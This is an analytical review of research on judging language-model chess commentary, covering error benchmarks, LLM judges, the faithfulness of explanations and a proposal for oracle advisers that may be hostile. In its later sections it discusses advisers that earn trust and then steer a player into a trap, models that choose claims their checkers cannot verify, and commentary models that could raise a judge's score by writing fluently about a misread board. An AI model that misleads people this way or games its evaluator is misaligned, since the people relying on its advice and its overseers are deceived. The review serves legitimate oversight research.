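### What the models got right and wrong

The benchmark has 325 position-move pairs. Seventy-five come from *Logical Chess: Move by Move*, a teaching book in which Irving Chernev comments on every move of its games, and 50 from an online study of the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decides who plays the world champion. These 125 have expert points. The other 200 pairs come from 100 positions where players rated about 2000 would make mistakes fairly often, according to Maia2, a program that predicts human moves. Each position appears once with the engine's best move and once with the predicted mistake, which is close to what the commentary test needs.

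Six language models received each position as a FEN string, together with the move, and had to explain the move to an intermediate player. Four of them did this twice, once without the chess tools and once with them.

| Model | Tools | Sub-claim error rate | Precision | Recall | Bad-move F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 22.0% | 53.9% | 44.6% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 9.2% | 59.4% | 44.0% | 97.6 |
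| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 20.8% | 55.3% | 45.3% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 13.4% | 56.4% | 58.3% | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 10.8% | 74.3% | 58.2% | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 7.5% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 36.7% | 40.5% | 30.1% | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 14.4% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 44.1% | 24.7% | 16.0% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 55.5% | 22.0% | 13.9% | 27.6 |

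Tools reduced the sub-claim error rate of every model that had them, and more than halved it for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Precision improved much less, rising by about five points for GPT-5.4 and staying within about a point for Claude and Gemini. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but models with tools may put more checkable detail into each claim, which would give each claim more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent, GPT-5.4's figures would imply about two and a half sub-claims per claim without tools and more than five with them. The judge still found an error in about 40% of the claims GPT-5.4 made with tools.

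The kinds of error also changed with model size and tools. The two small Qwen models mostly put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal moves. The larger models seldom did this, but without tools they lost track of the board a few moves into a line. With tools, most of the remaining errors were tactical, such as overlooking a defence or calling a sequence forced when it was not. The Qwen models produced these results without written reasoning. When Hebbar and colleagues turned reasoning on, Qwen3-8B used up its output limit in 46 of 50 trials before it wrote any commentary.

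GPT-5.4 with tools called 43 moves bad, including all 41 that Stockfish had labelled bad. Stockfish also supplied the tool's answers, so a model could get nearly full marks by repeating what the engine returned. Hebbar and colleagues accept that the gain comes mainly from using engine evidence, not from better chess. More surprisingly, Gemini made the fewest factual errors but missed more than half of the bad moves with the same engine available, so commentary can be accurate in nearly every detail and still fail to warn the reader that a move is a mistake.

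The F1 scores for Gemini and DeepSeek also seem to be based on fewer moves than the stated 265. Gemini with tools caught 45.0% of the bad moves, which is possible with 20 bad moves (nine caught) but not with 41. The comparison between models with and without tools is more reliable than the ranking of the models.

Recall was low throughout. Even the best result, from Gemini with tools, left out about two in five of the expert's points. Tools made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's recall but raised DeepSeek's by 27 percentage points and Claude's by 13, so an engine can help a model find the important ideas but doesn't always do so.

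### A judge that does not check facts

A simpler alternative is to ask a language model to rate the commentary out of five. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a judge, GCC-Eval, along with a method for writing commentary from chess concepts such as king safety. GCC-Eval prompts a GPT model to rate a comment for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. For the first two, the prompt includes a chess engine's score for the move, the expected reply and the best alternatives. This information helps the judge decide whether the move was good, but not whether a knight is pinned or a file is open. GCC-Eval also has no rating for correctness.

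Kim and colleagues had good reasons to think GCC-Eval worked. They asked five players, with an average Chess.com rating of 1776, to rate 250 comments on 50 moves. GCC-Eval's ratings correlated with the players' at 0.40 for relevance and 0.56 for completeness. Older measures, which count the words a comment shares with a human-written one, correlated slightly negatively with the players' ratings.

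The average scores are less encouraging. The players found comments by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, about as relevant as comments by people on a chess forum, scoring them 0.49 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. GCC-Eval scored their relevance at 0.79 and 0.51. It therefore strongly preferred GPT-4o's comments, which the players rated far less correct, at 0.36 against 0.62. The players agreed with each other about correctness much more than about any other quality, so correctness is a strange quality to leave out.

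Hebbar and colleagues tested GCC-Eval on 500 commentaries. ACT-Eval found at least half of the sub-claims wrong in 264 of them. GCC-Eval scored 39.8% of these 264 at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, and 25.0% at least 4 for completeness. One commentary received 4.9 although two of its three claims were false.

This comparison is a little unfair to GCC-Eval, since a false statement can still be relevant to the move. Hebbar and colleagues do not report how many of the other 236 commentaries got high scores, so the test cannot show how well GCC-Eval separates good commentary from bad. It does show that commentary with a high score can be false, and people were likely to treat high scores as evidence of accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggested training commentary models on GCC-Eval scores instead of human ratings. A model trained this way could raise its score by writing more smoothly about a board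 it had misread.

Judge models miss false claims because they have the same gaps in chess skill as the models that write the commentary. A model that can't work out that c4 blocks the queen will miss the same mistake in another model's commentary. General skill at assessing text helps little, because the false version of the sentence reads just like the true one.

### Testing the judge against chess players

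ACT-Eval's judge is also a language model, so Hebbar and colleagues tested how much the tools help it. They took 29 claims that four chess players had all marked as wrong with high confidence, and had GPT-5.4 check them again without tools. In this small sample, it missed 14 of the errors (48%), while the version with tools missed six (21%).

The 29 claims come from a broader comparison between the judge and the players, whose Lichess blitz ratings were between 1800 and 2200. Each player assessed 50 atomic claims and could see the board and an engine's analysis, but not the judge's verdict. Players agreed with the judge on 69% to 83% of the claims, and pairs of players agreed with each other on 73% to 91%. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the judge falls within the range of human agreement, although its average agreement with the players, 74.5%, is near the bottom of that range.

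Even this agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because of how the claims were chosen. ACT-Eval had rejected 70% of the 50 claims and passed 30%. The players agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections but only 14% to 57% of its passes. Since the players thought most of the claims were wrong, a program that rejected all 50 without looking at the board would have agreed with them about as often as ACT-Eval did.

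Part of the disagreement over passed claims may come from the scoring. The players could answer "mostly correct", and Hebbar and colleagues counted this as incorrect, because the judge rejects a claim if any part of it fails. But the judge is also instructed to read informal claims charitably, so it may have passed some claims that a player would call "mostly correct".

The 21% figure probably also understates the share of errors the judge misses. The judge had passed only about 15 of the 50 claims, and these included six clear errors. In ordinary commentary it passes a much larger share of claims, such as 59% of GPT-5.4's tool-backed ones. If the sample's proportions carried over to 100 such claims, the judge would pass 59, including about 24 clear errors, and reject 41, including about 27 more. It would then miss 24 of 51 errors, or nearly half. This estimate is rough because it relies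 on only about 15 passed claims, but a sample made up mostly of rejected claims is bound to make the miss rate look too low.

Hebbar and colleagues at first take the missed errors to mean that the true error rates are higher than reported, and in their analysis of the tools they call the reported rates lower bounds. In the limitations section they withdraw this and call the rates estimates that depend on the judge, because the judge also rejects true claims. In their example, it rejected the claim that after Black's knight goes to c6, White cannot prevent it from going on to b4. The judge had tried several replies by White and found that the knight could still go to b4 after them, which supports the claim. The tools had returned correct information, but the judge misread it.

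Hebbar and colleagues also reran the evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge instead of GPT-5.4, for commentary by three of the models with tools. The order of the models by error rate stayed the same, but the rates changed. GPT-5.4's rose from 9.5% to 12.8% on the positions that both judges scored, while Gemini's fell from 7.5% to 3.2%. Gemini may have judged its own commentary too leniently, or, as the stronger chess model, it may have accepted true claims that GPT-5.4 had rejected. The researchers found cases where GPT-5.4 had rejected true claims that Gemini accepted, but only human ratings of the disputed claims could show how much of the gap these cases explain.

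Recall also depends on the judge. Two of the players checked 25 commentaries against the expert points, and their scores correlated at 0.73 and 0.75 with the judge's and at 0.84 with each other. The judge was stricter, giving an average recall of 0.33, while the players gave 0.41 and 0.47. Gemini was stricter still and lowered each model's recall by about 10 points. The best model's recall of 60.9% is therefore probably lower than human judges would give, but the models' recall would have to be far higher for their coverage to be good.

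None of this tests how well players can judge the commentary unaided, because they had an engine's analysis in front of them. The same materials could be used to test that by hiding the analysis from a second group of players and scoring their answers against the first group's. The models also weren't instructed to defend bad moves, so their errors were unintentional. A deliberately misleading model could choose claims that the tools can't check.

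### Later models and other readers

The models tested in the ACT-Eval paper are no longer the newest, and there appear to be no published ACT-Eval results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 as of early December 2026. These newer models play better chess than most of those tested and probably make fewer basic errors about the board.

*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision*, from October 2026, applies a similar judge with 18 tools to a model trained for the task. Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 expert annotations lowered its sub-claim error rate from 61.5% to 39.0%. When the researchers first taught the model to pick good moves, work out the board after a move and name legal moves, the rate fell to 23.2%. This is close to GPT-5.4's rate without tools, though that was measured on a different and much smaller set of positions. However, in a version of the experiment that used a text diagram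 of the board, the trained model proposed illegal sequences more often than the original had, apparently because it had begun to give longer lines.

Bhaskar and colleagues assessed newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, but returned to scoring each whole explanation out of five. Their judge receives Stockfish's three best lines and an automatic blunder check, which should help it catch bad moves. It is also supposed to penalise false descriptions, such as calling a move a fork when it does not attack two pieces. The prompt provides no tool for looking up what a piece attacks, so the judge has to work this out itself, as GPT-5.4 did when it missed 48% of the errors. Fluency scores did not follow playing strength. C1-4B, a small model that lost all 32 of its games, scored 4.94 out of 5, while Queen, the strongest player tested, scored 4.45.

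A model judge can also differ from human readers about which explanation is better. Cui and colleagues gave 30 university students puzzles from a children's book on tactics, sometimes with the book's solution and sometimes with a description by OpenAI's o3 model. They scored the resulting play on a scale from 0 to 1, where the best possible result was 0.722.

| Player | No description | Book's solution | o3's description |
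|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

The students did slightly better with the book's description, and o3 did slightly better with its own. The difference for the students is small compared with the variation among them, and it depends on the opponent. The scores above are for an opponent that picked the replies the player handled worst. When the opponent followed only the engine's first choice, the students scored 0.604 with o3's description and 0.573 with the book's. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 explained the main line well but prepared people less well for other replies. An experimenter who tested the descriptions only on o3 would have chosen o3's in both cases, and would not have learned that they left people less prepared for unexpected replies.

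## Whether an explanation gives the real reason for a move

A checker such as ACT-Eval can confirm every claim in a commentary without showing that any of them is the reason the engine chose the move. A faithful explanation gives the reasons that produced the choice, whereas a plausible one only has to give reasons a reader would accept. The difference matters for oversight because people use explanations to predict what a system will do next. If an adviser recommends a good move for a bad reason, the same reason may lead to a bad recommendation in the next game, and a reader who was given only a plausible explanation of the first move would have no reason to expect it.

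### Eliciting Latent Chess Knowledge

The goal of Eliciting Latent Chess Knowledge (ELCK), a proposal on LessWrong, is an AI analyst that can explain the moves of top engines as well as the best human analysts do. The name comes from Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), a research programme at the Alignment Research Center on getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer.

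The harder versions of ELCK add these conditions:

1. The analyst may use an engine, but may not train on analysis by players rated above some limit. The researcher then lowers the limit.
2. The analyst may explore only a certain number of positions for each move of the game. The researcher then lowers that number too.
3. The same training process must also produce a world-class analyst for another board game, such as Go or Othello, without substantial changes.

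If the rating limit is 1500, an analyst that produces master-level explanations cannot have copied them from masters. The limit would be hard to enforce on today's language models, which were trained on a lot of chess writing by people whose ratings nobody recorded. The cap on positions stops the analyst from working out every point by search, so it has to rely more on general understanding.

None of these restrictions removes the main difficulty, which the proposal's author points out. It is hard to reward an analyst for giving the true reason for a move without also rewarding it for giving the reason a human would give. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the general problem. Suppose people train a model to answer questions truthfully and never make a mistake when they mark its answers. A model that tells the truth will get the same marks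 as one that tells the markers what they already believe, so the training does nothing to favour the truthful model. The two models give different answers only on questions where the markers' beliefs are wrong, and those are the questions for which people most need a truthful model.

The top players who rate the analysis in ELCK can reject a false or shallow explanation of a superhuman engine's move. But if the engine's reason is one they would never have thought of, they may well rate a familiar reason above the real one.

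### True claims that miss the reason

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a real position that shows how this can happen. A grandmaster chose the natural 9.Be3, which develops a bishop and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, plays 9.Bg5. Suppose a commentator explains that AlphaZero's move brings the bishop into play and attacks the knight on f6, and that the bishop can retreat to e3 if Black drives it away by moving a pawn to h6.

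All of this is true and would pass a claim-by-claim check, but it doesn't explain why AlphaZero would take two moves to get the bishop to a square it could have reached in one. According to Schut and colleagues, 9.Bg5 is meant to provoke 9...h6, which the commentator treated as a drawback. In one line, the bishop then retreats to e3 and Black castles. After exchanges on d4, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a terrible trade. Here White is better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost.

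Even this better explanation is the researchers' own interpretation of AlphaZero's search. Like other engines, AlphaZero searches and scores positions without giving reasons in words, and Schut and colleagues note that many conceptual explanations may fit the same choice. The real reason for such an engine's move is a calculation, so in practice we can judge a short description of it by how well it predicts the calculation's result in other positions.

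### Steering commentary with engine tags

In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), Lee, Wu and colleagues tied commentary to an engine by letting the engine determine part of its content. They collected about 374,000 comments on moves from an online chess forum and used small models to label many features of the comments, including whether they called the move good or bad and which other moves they suggested. They then trained a language model to write comments that fit the labels. For a new move, the engine Leela Chess Zero supplies the labels. It compares the chance of winning after the move with the chance after the best move, turns the difference into a label such as "good" or "blunder", and names the move it rates best.

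The verdict and the suggested move therefore come from the engine, but the rest of the sentence does not. In one example, the model correctly called a move good but justified this with a false statement about White's rooks. Of the six types of forum comment, Lee and colleagues concentrated on three: descriptions of the move, verdicts on its quality and comparisons with other moves. They left out comments that give the reason for a move, and warned that the model's comments of the remaining types are likely to be wrong without further tags.

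Crowdworkers who had solved simple checkmate puzzles compared the system's comments with those of other models. They preferred the system's comments to those of an earlier commentary model in 72% to 75% of cases, depending on the type of comment. The more useful comparison is with a model that saw the same board but had no tags, and they preferred the system's comments to that model's in only 54% to 59% of cases. Each of these lower figures is based on 100 samples, so chance alone could explain any one of them, but together they suggest a slight preference. The crowdworkers also sometimes disagreed with accurate commentary, apparently because they disagreed with Leela. Lee and colleagues conclude that human judgement may not be good enough to evaluate superhuman systems.

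### Reading concepts from an engine's network

Kim and colleagues studied the internal activations of the chess engine Leela. They had Stockfish 8, an older engine with a hand-written scoring formula, rate 200,000 positions for 21 concepts such as king safety, space and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). For each concept, they compared the top 5% of positions with the bottom 5% and found the direction in Leela's activations that best separated the two groups. A new position's score for the concept is how far its activations lie along that direction.

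To explain a move, the program calculates every concept score before and after it. It then gives GPT-4o the concepts that changed most and an engine's evaluation, and GPT-4o writes the comment. The five players who rated commentary for the study compared this method with four others on the same 50 moves. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Source of comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Fluency | Words |
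|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 15.6 |
| Earlier commentary model | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 28.5 |

When GPT-4o was given concepts, its comments were about as accurate as those of forum members and covered much more. The concepts may not explain all of this, because the prompt also listed every attack on the board. The changes in errors are consistent with that list having helped. References to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 28% of comments for GPT-4o with an engine evaluation to 20% for this version, and tactical misunderstandings fell from 40% to 26%. Misunderstandings of long-term advantages did not become less common (26% and 28%), although concepts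 such as space and king safety should help most with these.

The study's questions did not cover whether the stated reason was the engine's, and the players could not have known. The comments on one queen move, Qd3, show how much stated reasons can differ. A forum member wrote about exchanging rooks to get at the king. On its own, GPT-4o wrongly praised the move for avoiding exchanges, and with an engine evaluation it wrongly mentioned a threat to capture a rook. When the program supplied three concepts (pawns, Black's passed pawns and the safety of White's king), GPT-4o wrote that the queen supports the advance of a passed pawn, and did not mention the king. So the concepts influence the explanation, but the language model still determines which ones appear in it.

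A move's effects on the board can also differ from the reason someone played it. Capturing a queen to stop a checkmate changes the material score greatly, but winning material might not be the reason for the capture. The moves in the study came from games on a forum, so the concept scores show what Leela's network detects in moves chosen by people, not by Leela.

A network can also contain a concept without using it. Kim and colleagues detected their concepts with an average accuracy of 91%, though only on positions from the two extremes, which are the easiest to tell apart. To show that a concept affects the choice of move, a researcher would have to strengthen or weaken it inside the network and see whether the move changes. Schut and colleagues note that such causal links are known to be hard to establish in concept-based explanation.

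Human concepts may also describe an engine's calculation poorly. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network of grandmaster strength and found that its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. The accuracy was only 50% to 65% in deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. Kim and colleagues' 91% came from one of Leela's last layers, which seems to conflict with this finding, although they used an easier test and a different network and concepts. Still, a commentator limited to human concepts may be describing an early stage of the calculation.

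### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues avoided this limit by starting without human labels. Their method compares the line AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it searched and rejected. For each position in a line, the network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers look for another list, v, such that the product v · z is higher throughout the chosen line than in the matching positions of the rejected ones. They also keep as many entries of v at zero as possible. The resulting v represents a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's preferred plan increases and the alternatives do not. Reversing the comparison finds things the plan avoids.

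This method produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if that version could then find the full version's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

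Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
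| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since the mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3 if each concept counts equally. Even with the larger error, the gain would be bigger than chance usually produces.

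What the grandmasters learned is less certain. They may just have noticed that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players this strong, who look for non-obvious ideas anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would have helped to settle the question. The researchers used such a control when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, and training on a concept's own examples worked much better than training on random ones.

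This is still the best of the three methods for testing real reasons, because the score depends on predicting what AlphaZero does in a new position. A persuasive but mistaken idea of its plans would not have helped. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects the study to ELK through the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should scale to superhuman systems. But the study's method produces no written explanation, so a judge in the commentary test would have only the examples to read. The study's researchers wrote their own descriptions of the concepts and warn that these may not fully capture them.

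### When the written reasoning does not match the move

Language models that choose their own chess moves often write out their reasoning first, so that reasoning could in principle cause the choice. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tested a weaker requirement, that the reasoning should fit the move. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in two stages. In the first, one version learned mainly to name the best move immediately, while another learned mainly to write out the next four to six half-moves of best play and the resulting change in the engine's score. In the second, each version reasoned in words before answering and was rewarded for good answers, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

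A larger model then scored the reasoning from 1 to 10 on 400 positions. The score averages ratings of how effective the reasoning was, how efficient it was, and how well it fitted the final answer. Move quality in the table is the average rank of the model's legal moves, where 1 is the best move available and 0 the worst.

| First-stage training | Second stage | Legal moves among those mentioned | Reasoning score | Move quality |
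|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 12% | 6.4 | 0.56 |
| Single moves | Before | 48% | 5.7 | 0.62 |
| Single moves | After | 83% | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| Lines of moves | Before | 48% | 5.7 | 0.60 |
| Lines of moves | After | 88% | 5.3 | 0.75 |
| Both | After | 90% | 5.3 | 0.83 |

The model trained on single moves learned to play much better, and more of the moves it mentioned were legal, but its reasoning became less faithful and often had little to do with the move it chose. Checking each claim or the moves themselves would have shown an improvement. The judge had instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so the untrained model's reasoning scored 6.4 for faithfulness even though only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal.

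Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on single moves gave the model chess skill that it could not express in words, so it may have been rationalising moves it had already chosen. Training on lines of moves may have taught it how positions develop, which it could then use in its written reasoning. Training on both kinds of data produced the best player of the three without the collapse in reasoning, so a model can improve at chess without its reasoning becoming less coherent. However, in a smaller experiment with lines alone, the reasoning score fell from 5.0 to 2.4, so training on lines does not reliably prevent the collapse. Because the score is an average, it is also unclear how much of that fall came from reasoning that did not fit the answer.

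Dionisopoulos and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it is consistent with the final move, which is a lower standard than giving the real cause. If the reasoning supports a knight move and the model moves a rook, the reasoning does not explain the choice. But even if the model moves the knight, it may have selected the move first and generated the reasoning to fit it. A better test would alter the reasoning halfway through, for example by inserting a refutation of the knight move, and check whether the model's move changes.

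Matching text is also easy to produce on purpose. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of good chess reasoning to train a small model on. They gave Gemini 3 Flash puzzles with Stockfish's solutions and told it to reason as if it did not know the answers. They also told it not to mention engine scores or give any sign that it had received the solution. The explanations were supposed to read like a grandmaster working out the position.

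The explanations worked as training material. The small model trained on them, C1-4B, solved 48.1% of the test puzzles without seeing the solutions, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash unaided. But Gemini 3 Flash's score suggests that many of the explanations it wrote describe finding moves it could not have found itself. Tang and colleagues call the explanations faithful, which is fair if they mean that the explanations stick to Stockfish's line, but the explanations don't record how Gemini 3 Flash or Stockfish arrived at the move. A judge should therefore not credit an explanation merely because it considers a few candidate moves and rejects some of them before reaching its answer.

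### Testing a reason on other lines

The ELCK proposal argues that chess is still easier than the general problem, because exploring other branches of the game provides something like ground truth about reasons. The argument has some force, because a reason implies that things would have gone differently if some feature of the position had been different, and an engine can check many such implications.

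A researcher can test the explanations of 9.Bg5 in this way. Developing the bishop cannot be the whole reason, since 9.Be3 develops it too. If the point is to provoke the pawn move, the queen sacrifice should work with the pawn on h6 and fail without it, and Schut and colleagues found that it does. If 9.Bg5 is still clearly better than 9.Be3 when Black ignores the bishop on move 9, there must be a further reason for AlphaZero's choice.

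If an engine chooses moves by their scores, and changing one feature of the position makes another move score higher, that is good evidence that the feature helped to determine the choice. But the tests have to use the engine whose move needs explaining. Stockfish could show that the pawn on h6 matters in this position without showing whether AlphaZero's choice depended on it. Schut and colleagues suggested letting people try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, but left this for future work.

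Such tests are better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one. If a move has two good reasons and either would be enough, removing one does not change the choice of move, so a real reason can look irrelevant. Features such as space and piece activity are spread across the board, so an experimenter cannot remove them without changing much else. Two explanations may also agree on every line that anyone checks but differ on other lines.

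An engine can show that a language model's stated reason for a move is a good one, but not that the model chose the move for that reason. The model may instead have picked it because it resembled a move in a famous game. To find out, a researcher would have to give the model altered positions and see whether its choices change as its explanation implies. Human judges could also predict the model's moves in those positions, with one group reading the explanation and another seeing only the original move. If the explanation is faithful, the first group should predict better. Kim and colleagues mention a related measure, counterfactual simulatability, as a possible way to assess how much commentary teaches beginners, but their study only asked players to rate the comments.

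## A 2020 proposal for chess advisers that may want the player to lose

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed training chess advisers to mislead on purpose, whereas the mistakes in the commentary experiments were unintentional. They were interested in oracles, AI systems that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. Some researchers have suggested building the first superintelligent systems as oracles, so that a system with bad aims could do harm only through its answers. Miller and colleagues consider this approach only moderately promising and expect it to work for a short time at best, but they think the stakes are high enough to justify studying it.

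In the proposed game, a person plays chess with the help of one AI adviser that is much stronger than either player. A random draw makes the adviser either friendly, always wanting the player to win, or hostile, always wanting the player to lose. The player knows the odds but not the result. The odds are bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player can benefit from the adviser only by telling good advice from bad.

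### Training the four players

Miller and colleagues suggest creating the advisers through self-play, as with AlphaZero. The training needs four programs: the player, the friendly adviser, the hostile adviser and the opponent. The player has to be a program at this stage because the training takes millions of games. People could play that role later, and their games could train the advisers further.

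The adviser sends a message before each of the player's moves. The message may suggest one move, suggest several, or add reasons, depending on the version of the game. Both advisers are stronger than the player because they have more computing power. Researchers could vary the length of the messages, the skill gap and whether the player can ask questions to find out what makes advice from a doubtful source usable.

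The player and the opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that any advantage must come from the adviser. Two copies of the same program would start out equal, but learning to deal with an adviser would probably change how the player plays, so the researchers would have to compare the two programs again without advisers and adjust the programs' computing power.

The opponent trains separately, against itself, and learns nothing from its games with the player. Otherwise it could adapt to the advisers, who would then have to take that into account. Miller and colleagues want to leave out this complication because people would probably begin by asking a real oracle about the natural world, for example how to cure cancer, and a disease does not change its behaviour because doctors have consulted an oracle.

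To check whether the advice influences the player, the researchers could make the player choose a move before hearing it, then allow the player only to keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed. Any switch must then be due to the advice, and a chess engine can be used to check whether it was an improvement. However, the adviser's reasons might convince the player that its own move loses without making the proposed move look any safer, and the rule would prevent the player from choosing a third move.

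### When blind trust pays

A player can sometimes benefit from advice without being able to judge it. Suppose one of N doors hides a prize, the adviser knows which, and the player may open only one. A friendly adviser names the right door and a hostile one names an empty door. A player who follows the advice wins with probability p, the chance that the adviser is friendly, while one who picks at random wins with probability 1/N. Following is therefore better whenever p is greater than 1/N. With ten doors and a 20% chance that the adviser is friendly, following the advice doubles the player's chance of winning from 10% to 20%. When p is below 1/N, avoiding the named door does not solve the problem, because a hostile adviser that expected this could sometimes name the right one.

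Something similar happens in chess when a player is losing badly. Let a be the player's expected score without advice, f the expected score when following a friendly adviser, and h the expected score when following a hostile one. Blind trust pays if

p × f + (1 − p) × h > a, or p > (a − h) / (f − h)

How high p must be depends heavily on the position, as two invented examples show. In a level position with a = 0.5, f = 0.9 and h = 0.1, p must be above 0.5. In a nearly lost position with a = 0.05, f = 0.4 and h = 0, p only has to be above 0.125, because the player has little left to lose.

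A player who accepts advice in a lost position shows no skill at judging it. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the player's own estimate of its winning chances and comparing it with how often the player changes its move. Another option is to use a game such as go and have players maximise their final score, because a player who is behind can then always end up further behind.

### How an adviser can prove that it is friendly

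The player would gain much more if the adviser's behaviour revealed which kind it was. In what game theorists call a separating equilibrium, friendly and hostile advisers act differently, so the player can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium they act alike, and the player learns nothing about which kind it has. In either equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. A friendly adviser wants separation, while a hostile one wants pooling or, better still, to be mistaken for a friendly one.

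Miller and colleagues illustrate separation with a game in which the player opens two doors in turn, and the adviser suggests a door each time. One door hides a large prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. They give no figures, so suppose there are 12 doors and the prizes are worth 10 and 1.

A friendly adviser first names the door with the great prize. The player finds it, trusts the adviser and collects the small prize too, for a total of 11. A hostile adviser could earn the same trust only by revealing the great prize, which would leave the player with at least 10, so it names an empty door instead. The player then knows that the adviser is hostile and picks one of the other 11 doors at random, which yields (10 + 1)/11 = 1 on average. Finding the great prize therefore proves that the adviser is friendly. If both kinds of adviser are equally likely, a player who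 follows the first suggestion gets 6 on average, compared with about 1.8 for opening two doors at random.

Now suppose another door hides a trap that takes 100 from the player, but only if the player opens that door second. A hostile adviser can name the great prize first, win the player's trust and then name the trap, leaving the player with −90. The player can therefore no longer conclude that an adviser who names the great prize is friendly. Miller and colleagues conclude that this game has no separating equilibrium, because a hostile adviser would copy anything that made the player trust a friendly one. If the player always ignored the second suggestion, a hostile adviser would have no reason to copy. A hostile adviser might therefore copy only some of the time, but that would be enough to keep the player suspicious.

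Their argument seems to overlook that a friendly adviser can prove itself by naming the trap first, as long as the player can see that the opened door held the trap. Under these rules the trap is harmless if the player opens it first, so the adviser can name the great prize second, for a total of 10. A hostile adviser would not copy this, because once the trap is gone the worst it can do is send the player to an empty door, for a total of 0. If it names an empty door first instead, the player has to guess among 11 doors that include the trap, and loses about 8 on average.

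Chess resembles the game with the trap because one blunder can undo thirty good moves. An adviser could help the player win a rook and then recommend a move that allows checkmate. The chess equivalent of opening the trap first might be for the adviser to suggest exchanges that lead to a simple ending the player can win without further advice.

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) had already modelled how someone with uncertain motives becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and when they would benefit from exploiting that reputation. In chess, a run of good recommendations is therefore weak evidence that the adviser is friendly if the game's most important decision is still to come.

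### Why a friendly adviser may hold back the best move

Perfect play can look very strange to people, particularly in endgames, and a hostile adviser can say anything that a friendly one can. Miller and colleagues conclude that a friendly adviser may need to suggest strong moves that also look strong to the player. Suppose the best move is a queen sacrifice that would raise the player's winning chances by 20 percentage points, but the player would accept it only one time in ten. A plainer move would raise them by 8 points, and the player would accept it three times in four. On average, suggesting the sacrifice would raise the player's chances by 2 points, and suggesting the plainer move would raise them by 6.

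The player also has to find the moves that come next. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using teams of one strong engine and one weak one, Maia-1100. A coin flip before each move decided which teammate would play it, and the two could not consult each other. The researchers built an engine that looked two half-moves ahead and allowed for the chance that a Maia would make the next move. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led by a small version of Leela, although the engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. It lost slightly more winning probability per move than Leela did (1.37 points against 1.16), but its weak partner lost much less than Leela's partner (3.37 against 4.21). No one gave or judged advice in these games, so trust played no part, but the results show that a strong player's best move can be a poor choice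 when a weaker player has to continue from it.

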